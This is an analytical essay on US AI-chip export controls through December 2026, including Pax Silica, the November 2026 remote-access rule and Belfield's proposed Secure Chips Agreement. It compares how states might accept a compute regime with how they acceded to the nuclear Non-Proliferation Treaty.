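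The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the US Commerce Department that runs export controls, has said it aims to limit China's ability to buy advanced chips and to make them. The United States at first acted alone. Mondaq's *BIS Imposes New Controls Targeting China's Semiconductor And Advanced Computing Industries* (2022) said the long-term effect would depend largely on whether other chip-producing economies, such as Japan, South Korea and Taiwan, adopted similar controls. Japan and the Netherlands then restricted their own exports of chipmaking equipment. In October 2023 BIS extended its licence requirements to 43 countries, according to Mondaq's *Higher Fences And An Increasingly Bigger Yard* (2023), because Chinese buyers could get round the rules by ordering through other places.

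In January 2025, a week before it left office, the Biden administration extended chip export licensing to the whole world. Its rule sorted countries into three tiers, according to Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance*. Companies from 18 close allies, the top tier, could import advanced chips with few restrictions. China, Russia and other countries under an American arms embargo were in the bottom tier, with almost no access. Most of the world was in the middle tier, where each country was capped at roughly 50,000 advanced chips over three years. Small orders, such as those from universities, needed no licence, according to Semafor's *US announces new controls on artificial intelligence* (2025). Companies could run larger data centres with BIS's approval if they met security conditions and limited how much computing power they placed in each country.

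Members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty without nuclear weapons cannot become recognized nuclear-weapon states under it. But the chip tiers depended on how much the United States trusted each country, so a middle-tier government could hope to move up by cooperating.

The caps were never enforced. Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply, but that month the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule. It also warned that using Huawei's Ascend chips, the best-known Chinese alternative, risked violating American export law.

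President Trump's administration preferred to bargain with other governments. In December 2025 it launched Pax Silica, a group of states that cooperate on the supply chain for AI, with eleven signatories. The Atlantic Council's *Three elements Trump’s ‘Pax Silica’ needs to succeed* calls it more transactional than Biden's approach, since it seems to choose members for what they can contribute. Japan and South Korea make chips, Australia has minerals, and at least three members have committed money from their sovereign wealth funds. Thirty-five countries signed a declaration on AI "opportunity" in June 2026, according to The National's *US expands Pax Silica consortium's AI footprint* (2026). The signatories of an accord in November committed to more, promising stronger safeguards against the theft and illicit transfer of sensitive AI technology, as Business Today's *Nvidia chip row effect?*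 reports.

The administration also relaxed its chip export controls on China. In January 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) announced in *Department of Commerce Revises License Review Policy for Semiconductors Exported to China* (2026) that it would consider sales of Nvidia's H200 and similar chips case by case. The rule (BIS, 2026) limited the volume to half of what American customers bought.

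### The rules in December 2026

Until November 2026, Chinese companies could still legally rent American chips in other countries' data centres. American authorities also suspected Megaspeed, a Singapore company, of smuggling chips to China. On 16 November the Bureau of Industry and Security released a rule on remote access, which took effect on 19 November. The official notice, *Advancing national security through technology leadership and vigilant export controls*, gives the rule's purpose as stopping companies from using data centres in third countries to get round existing restrictions. It also formally ended the tier system of January 2025.

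| Buyer | Terms for advanced American AI chips |
|---|---|
| Companies based in China or another arms-embargoed country | A licence, wherever they operate |
| Buyers in about 40 countries, including most of the Middle East | A licence |
| Buyers in Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil | A licence, unless the buyer's parent company is American |
| Buyers in the United Arab Emirates | A licence, unless BIS has already approved the companies involved |
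| Buyers in most other countries, including Greece and India | No licence for the country as such |
| Any data centre that rents a large amount of compute to Chinese companies | A licence |

The last condition applies even in Germany or Japan. The threshold is 12 million units of "total processing performance", BIS's measure of computing power. That is about 750 of Nvidia's H100 chips, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). A data centre already above the threshold has 90 days to get a licence. If its operator will not say who its customers are, suppliers must presume that the data centre serves restricted companies, according to Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026).

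BIS put Brazil and the four Southeast Asian countries on the list because it thought chips sent there were too likely to end up in China. A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026) explains that the commerce secretary can add other countries. The Commerce Department has also threatened import restrictions against countries that tolerate evasion.

These rules may not last. BIS is taking comments until 19 January 2027. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) questions whether BIS has the legal power to regulate computing services, because BIS used to advise that its rules did not cover them and had asked Congress for new authority. The BIS announcement says that the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule and directed BIS to act, which WilmerHale takes as a sign of disagreement inside the government.

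### What the states in the middle did

The rule announced in January 2025 put 17 of the European Union's 27 members in the middle tier, including Poland, a NATO ally that hosted American troops. The European Commission objected the same day, saying the rule restricted some members and not others. Greece, also in the middle tier, had joined Pax Silica by June 2026, but the United States had dropped the caps a year earlier, so Greece's membership does not show that it would have accepted them.

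India, still outside the Non-Proliferation Treaty, had also joined Pax Silica by June 2026. Joining was a small concession, because members are asked to cooperate on supplies and guard against theft, but Pax Silica does not limit how much compute India may have. How India would respond to a binding cap is still unknown.

In return for accepting conditions, the United Arab Emirates got easier access to American technology on 10 July 2026, when the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) moved it into a more favoured group of countries. BIS's *Department of Commerce Eases Export Controls for UAE* (2026) cites the country's status as a "Major Defense Partner" and its support for Operation Epic Fury, the American campaign against Iran. The country had also committed to protecting American technology. AI chips were an exception. Morgan Lewis' *BIS Upgrades UAE Export Control Status* (2026) explains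 that only approved entities could get them on the easier terms, and the November rule required a licence for everyone else.

Malaysia had the most to lose from the November rule. In the first nine months of 2026 it approved data-centre and cloud projects worth 123.5 billion ringgit, more than a third of all its approved investment. On 25 November its second finance minister, Amir Hamzah Azizan, said, "We will comply" (The Straits Times, *Malaysia talks with US on AI chip curbs, tightens controls*). Malaysia also promised to tell its data centres not to serve companies on the American blacklist, and began talks with the United States. The bank CIMB estimated that in the worst case the rule would reduce Malaysia's economic growth in 2027 by 0.19 percentage points, a noticeable but tolerable loss for an economy growing at about 5 per cent.

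Singapore was just as cooperative. The day after the announcement, its prime minister, Lawrence Wong, said that American officials could check how companies in Singapore used their chips, though Singapore does not enforce other countries' export controls. HeadTopics' *US Tightens AI Chip Exports to Singapore and Malaysia* reports that the two governments agreed within a day to work on "continued trusted access". Singapore's ministries said they took the country's international reputation seriously, according to The Business Times' *Singapore to ‘carefully’ study new US advanced semiconductor export controls*.

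These governments gave no sign that they thought the arrangement fair. An American cloud company can bring chips into Malaysia by filing reports, while a Malaysian company needs a licence. CNA's *US chip export curbs test Southeast Asia’s AI ambitions* quotes Matthias Hendrichs, an adviser to AI companies, who expects the rule to hurt telecoms firms, research institutes and national AI projects that want to own their chips. Malaysia and Singapore gave way because they needed the chips, much as Italy gave way when Canada would supply uranium only if it ratified the treaty. But Italy's government also had to get the treaty through parliament, whereas no parliament in Southeast Asia has had to vote for the American rule.

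### Belfield's Secure Chips Agreement

*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) proposes turning the export controls into a treaty. An International AI Agency would set safety and security standards for frontier AI (the largest and most capable systems) and check that governments enforced them. Under a Secure Chips Agreement, members would refuse to export large quantities of the most advanced AI chips to any state the agency had not found compliant.

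A member would have to regulate its AI companies to the agency's standards and keep track of its chips. In return it could buy as many as it could afford. Ordinary computing would be unaffected, since Belfield and his co-authors estimate that these chips make up fewer than one in 400,000 of all chips. A state outside the agreement could join later by complying. Stockpiling would not protect it for long, because new chips soon make old ones obsolete.

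Belfield would build the system in stages. Governments would first give each advanced chip an identity number and record its owners in a registry, which could start with reports from only six companies. Auditors would then check a random sample. Later chips might contain hardware that confirms their location from the time they take to answer a coded signal. Members would cut off states outside the agreement only in the last stage.

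Belfield calls the Secure Chips Agreement a Non-Proliferation Treaty for AI, but it reverses who gives something up. Members of the nuclear treaty renounce the bomb while outsiders such as India keep it, whereas the agreement would give chips to its members and deny them to outsiders. This is closer to Article III of the treaty, which makes nuclear exports depend on inspection, than to the ban on weapons in Article II. Unlike the treaty, the agreement would have no permanent class of privileged members, at least on paper.

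In practice, the inequality would lie in who controls the supply. The main chip supply companies are in the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea, and Belfield thinks only those countries need to participate actively in the agreement. They could threaten to cut off Malaysia, which could not threaten them in return. Belfield also considers a joint project in which the United States and its allies would train the most advanced systems themselves. If the chip agreement were used to protect that project's lead, other states would be giving up a capability, and the agreement would be much more like the 1968 treaty.

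Belfield expects complaints about an unfair divide, and names the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia as large buyers that might resent losing access. He also accepts that the agreement would encourage smuggling and antagonise China. He replies to the last point that existing controls already shut China out, while an agreement would offer it a way back in. This argument was more persuasive in 2024 than after January 2026, when China could buy some advanced American chips without accepting any AI inspections.

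### What each explanation predicts

| Explanation | Prediction for a compute treaty | The record by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Security guarantees | Japan, South Korea and Thailand accept before Indonesia | Japan and South Korea have joined Pax Silica, but so have India and Kazakhstan |
| Assured supply | The Emirates and Malaysia accept inspection if they can count on getting chips | The Emirates made commitments and got easier terms for approved companies |
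| Regional reciprocity | Malaysia accepts if Singapore, Thailand and Indonesia do; China accepts only if the United States does | The American rule covers all four Southeast Asian states; China has condemned it |
| Status norm | Small states such as Costa Rica join once most others have | No agreed standard exists for them to meet |
| Supplier pressure | Malaysia and Singapore comply until another supplier can replace American chips | Both said within ten days that they would comply or cooperate |

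Comparing Thailand with Indonesia is a useful test of security guarantees, because both face the same licence rule but only Thailand is an American treaty ally. If alliances matter, Thailand should accept a treaty before Indonesia does. Brazil is harder to predict, because it was slow to join the Non-Proliferation Treaty even though the United States had promised to defend it.

We should not expect allies to accept quickly when their own industry is at stake, as the Netherlands shows. It is home to ASML, whose machines are essential for making the most advanced chips, and it joined Pax Silica only in June 2026. Even then, *US Secures Netherlands for Pax Silica Alliance in key win* (Martindale, 2026) reported continuing tension over restrictions in a proposed American law, the MATCH Act. The Netherlands had also been slow to ratify the Non-Proliferation Treaty, out of similar concern for its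 industry.

An offer of assured supply works only if the buyer believes it. Singapore belonged to Pax Silica by June 2026, but in November the United States still put it on the list of countries that need licences. Israel is also a member, and Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) warns that the same rule will disrupt Israeli chip designers that lack special approval. American policy on who may buy chips changed direction at least three times between January 2025 and November 2026. A government deciding whether to accept permanent inspections in return for chips would have good reason to ask for a binding supply contract, which Article IV of the Non-Proliferation Treaty did not provide.

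Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Indonesia compete for data centres. If only Malaysia checked its customers, the business could move to a neighbouring country, so each government should find the rules easier to accept when its neighbours have the same ones. The United States named all four on the same day, which removed much of that problem, whether or not it meant to. Belfield similarly argues that states with strict rules will not want to supply a "compute haven" that has none.

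Reciprocity matters differently between China and the United States, because China would gain little from a treaty that let American companies build any system they liked while inspectors limited Chinese companies. On 17 November its foreign ministry called the new controls economic coercion and promised countermeasures, according to IBTimes UK's *China Threatens Retaliation*.

Concern for status can do little to make states accept unequal access to AI chips until they agree on what a respectable state does with compute. Singapore's concern for its reputation is about smuggling and the rule of law, which affected a state's standing long before AI. Malaysia's diplomats have no standard for judging their country's conduct on compute, whereas Ukraine's could judge theirs by the Non-Proliferation Treaty. For now, concern for status may even make states less willing to accept unequal access, since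 Poland had reason to resent being placed in a lower tier than Germany.

### How chips differ from bombs

Most members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty gave up little by joining. But nearly every state would lose something under a strict limit on compute, because it is useful to banks, hospitals, factories and universities as well as armies. We therefore cannot expect a hundred governments to accept such a limit on the grounds that it would not affect them.

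How much this matters depends on whether a regime limits chips or only attaches conditions to them. Let *V* be the value to a state of all the advanced chips it wants. If it accepts the regime, it gets a share *m* of that value and bears a cost *k*, which includes inspection, lost Chinese customers and any Chinese retaliation. If it refuses, it gets a share *q* from other suppliers and suffers an American penalty *d*. It should accept if

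*mV* − *k* ≥ *qV* − *d*.

Suppose that *V* is 100, *k* is 20 and *d* is 5. If members can buy all the chips they want, *m* is 1, and the state accepts unless other suppliers can provide more than 85 per cent of the value. If a cap halves what it can buy, *m* is 0.5, and the state refuses if other suppliers can provide more than 35 per cent. As states need more compute, *V* rises, which makes them more willing to accept conditions while the alternatives are poor, but less willing to accept a cap that leaves them worse off than buying elsewhere. Belfield's agreement therefore has much better prospects than the caps of January 2025.

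China would be the main alternative supplier. The Soviet Union helped the United States limit nuclear sales, but China has the opposite interest in chips. It can also punish states for siding with the United States. Okun and Viterale note in *New US chip rules put pressure on Southeast Asian companies* that China's commerce ministry warned in May 2025 that companies enforcing the American restrictions on Huawei could break Chinese law. A Malaysian data centre might then have to violate one country's rules to obey the other's.

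China does not yet seem able to replace American chips. Its companies would have had less reason to rent them in Malaysia if Huawei could supply enough equally good ones. While China is short of advanced chips, it is also unlikely to export many. Belfield thought in 2024 that China was years, if not decades, from self-sufficiency. But if divisions among Western suppliers could make states slower to join the nuclear treaty, as Verdier argues, a rival power selling its own chips could do more damage.

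Chips are also harder to track than nuclear material. Inspectors can find traces of enriched uranium in a swipe of dust, but a chip leaves no such trace and looks like any other once it is in a server. Belfield is right, though, that a data centre large enough to train a frontier system is conspicuous, since it may use as much electricity as a city. Sales records may not show where chips are used. Singapore accounted for 22 per cent of Nvidia's reported chip revenue, but only about 1 per cent of the chips were in use there. A company can also use chips without possessing them. The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) points out that chips already installed can come under the new rule if their owner later rents them to a restricted customer.

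Poor detection weakens reciprocity most. A state that agrees to limits because its rival has done so needs to know that the rival is keeping its word. India could reasonably doubt an inspection system that counted the chips inside China but missed the ones that Chinese companies rented in a dozen other countries.

Finally, governments do not agree on what the danger is. Members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty at least agreed that they did not want nuclear-armed neighbours. The United States uses its controls mainly to keep China's military and intelligence services from gaining an advantage. This benefits the United States and Japan but does not obviously make Malaysia safer. Belfield assumes that governments will come to share a fear of unsafe AI systems, which would give Malaysia its own reason to want the rules. In June 2026 Jacob Helberg, the American official in charge of Pax Silica,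 said that governments should not approach AI "primarily through the lens of restriction".

### The case against the nuclear analogy

Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history, and collected the objections to doing so. Nuclear weapons are a narrow military technology, while AI is useful throughout the economy. AI is also digital and hard to detect. Private companies lead its development, experts disagree about its risks, and it is changing quickly and unpredictably.

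The objection about private companies is weaker than the one about the pace of change. Private companies also built reactors and enriched uranium in the 1970s, and governments still controlled their exports. But the IAEA agreed its standard inspection terms for treaty members only in the early 1970s, more than a decade after it was founded. If an AI agency took as long, the chips its rules covered would be out of use by the time it finished writing them.

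Boudreaux and colleagues, whose work Hatz discusses, argue that the superpowers could agree on the Non-Proliferation Treaty only once each was vulnerable to the other and both wanted to stop the bomb from spreading. In 1946 the Soviet Union rejected the Baruch Plan, an American proposal for international control of nuclear technology, because it seemed designed to preserve American dominance. If the United States and China are now closer to 1946 than to 1968, the history of accession to the treaty is the wrong one to study, because its members were deciding whether to join an arrangement that both superpowers already supported. No such arrangement exists for compute.

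CoCom, which Belfield mentions, might be a better precedent. Western governments used this Cold War committee to coordinate limits on sales of advanced technology to the Soviet bloc. Like the chip controls, it needed the agreement of the sellers but not the buyers. If a group of exporters ends up controlling access to compute, the outcome will depend on whether the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea keep enforcing the rules, and we can learn little about that from why Senegal or Egypt joined the NPT.

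Hatz defends the analogy by arguing that many of its uses do not depend on close similarity. It gives researchers concepts for describing strategic problems, can show which nuclear policies would fail for AI, and makes ambitious proposals easier to discuss. These are good reasons to study nuclear history, but not to forecast from it. A prediction about Malaysia based on Italy in 1975 requires the two cases to be alike in the respects that matter. They are alike in one, because both depended on a few foreign suppliers that were willing to act together, and the comparison is reasonable to that extent.

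### A ranking for compute

Supplier pressure is the best predictor of whether importing states would accept a regime of unequal access to AI chips. It explains the nuclear decisions most like today's, and the responses of Malaysia and Singapore are consistent with it. The supply chain for advanced chips is also more concentrated than the nuclear one ever was. Belfield notes that each controlled nuclear item has between 6 and 59 manufacturers, while many steps in making advanced chips depend on one to three companies.

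Assured supply comes second. It is partly the same mechanism, with chips as a reward instead of a threat, but it better predicts whether governments would consent. Pressure may be enough to make a government obey a licence rule, but one that has to let foreign inspectors into its data centres for decades, and defend this at home, will probably want a promise of chips in return. The Emirates' deal is the nearest example, although defence ties and help in a war also contributed to it, so we cannot tell how much the promise of chips achieved alone.

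Security guarantees come third. They help predict which states will be offered good terms and which will help enforce the rules. They are less useful for predicting how quickly a state will agree, as the Netherlands showed in both cases.

Regional reciprocity comes fourth for importing states, which mostly worry about losing business to neighbours. It would come first if a treaty limited the most powerful AI systems themselves, because the United States and China would then be giving up a military advantage and each would insist that the other do the same. Status comes last, and probably will until a large group of states has adopted a common standard. After that, it could bring in latecomers with little other inducement, as it did for the nuclear treaty.

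We can be moderately confident that pressure ranks first, but much less confident about the order of the rest. The most relevant evidence, the reaction to the November rule, was only weeks old in December 2026 and came mainly from two small trading states. Both were responding to a supplier's order, and neither had to ratify anything. The ranking also assumes that no one else can supply comparable chips in large numbers. If Huawei could, Malaysia and Brazil could bargain, as Brazil and Argentina did when they played nuclear exporters against each other. Pressure would then rank below whatever the two sides were willing to offer.

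Whether states would stay in such a regime might be easier to predict than whether they would join it. A state that leaves the Non-Proliferation Treaty faces serious consequences, but it keeps its reactors, enrichment plants and trained engineers. A state that left a chip agreement would keep only the chips it had already bought, which would soon be out of date.
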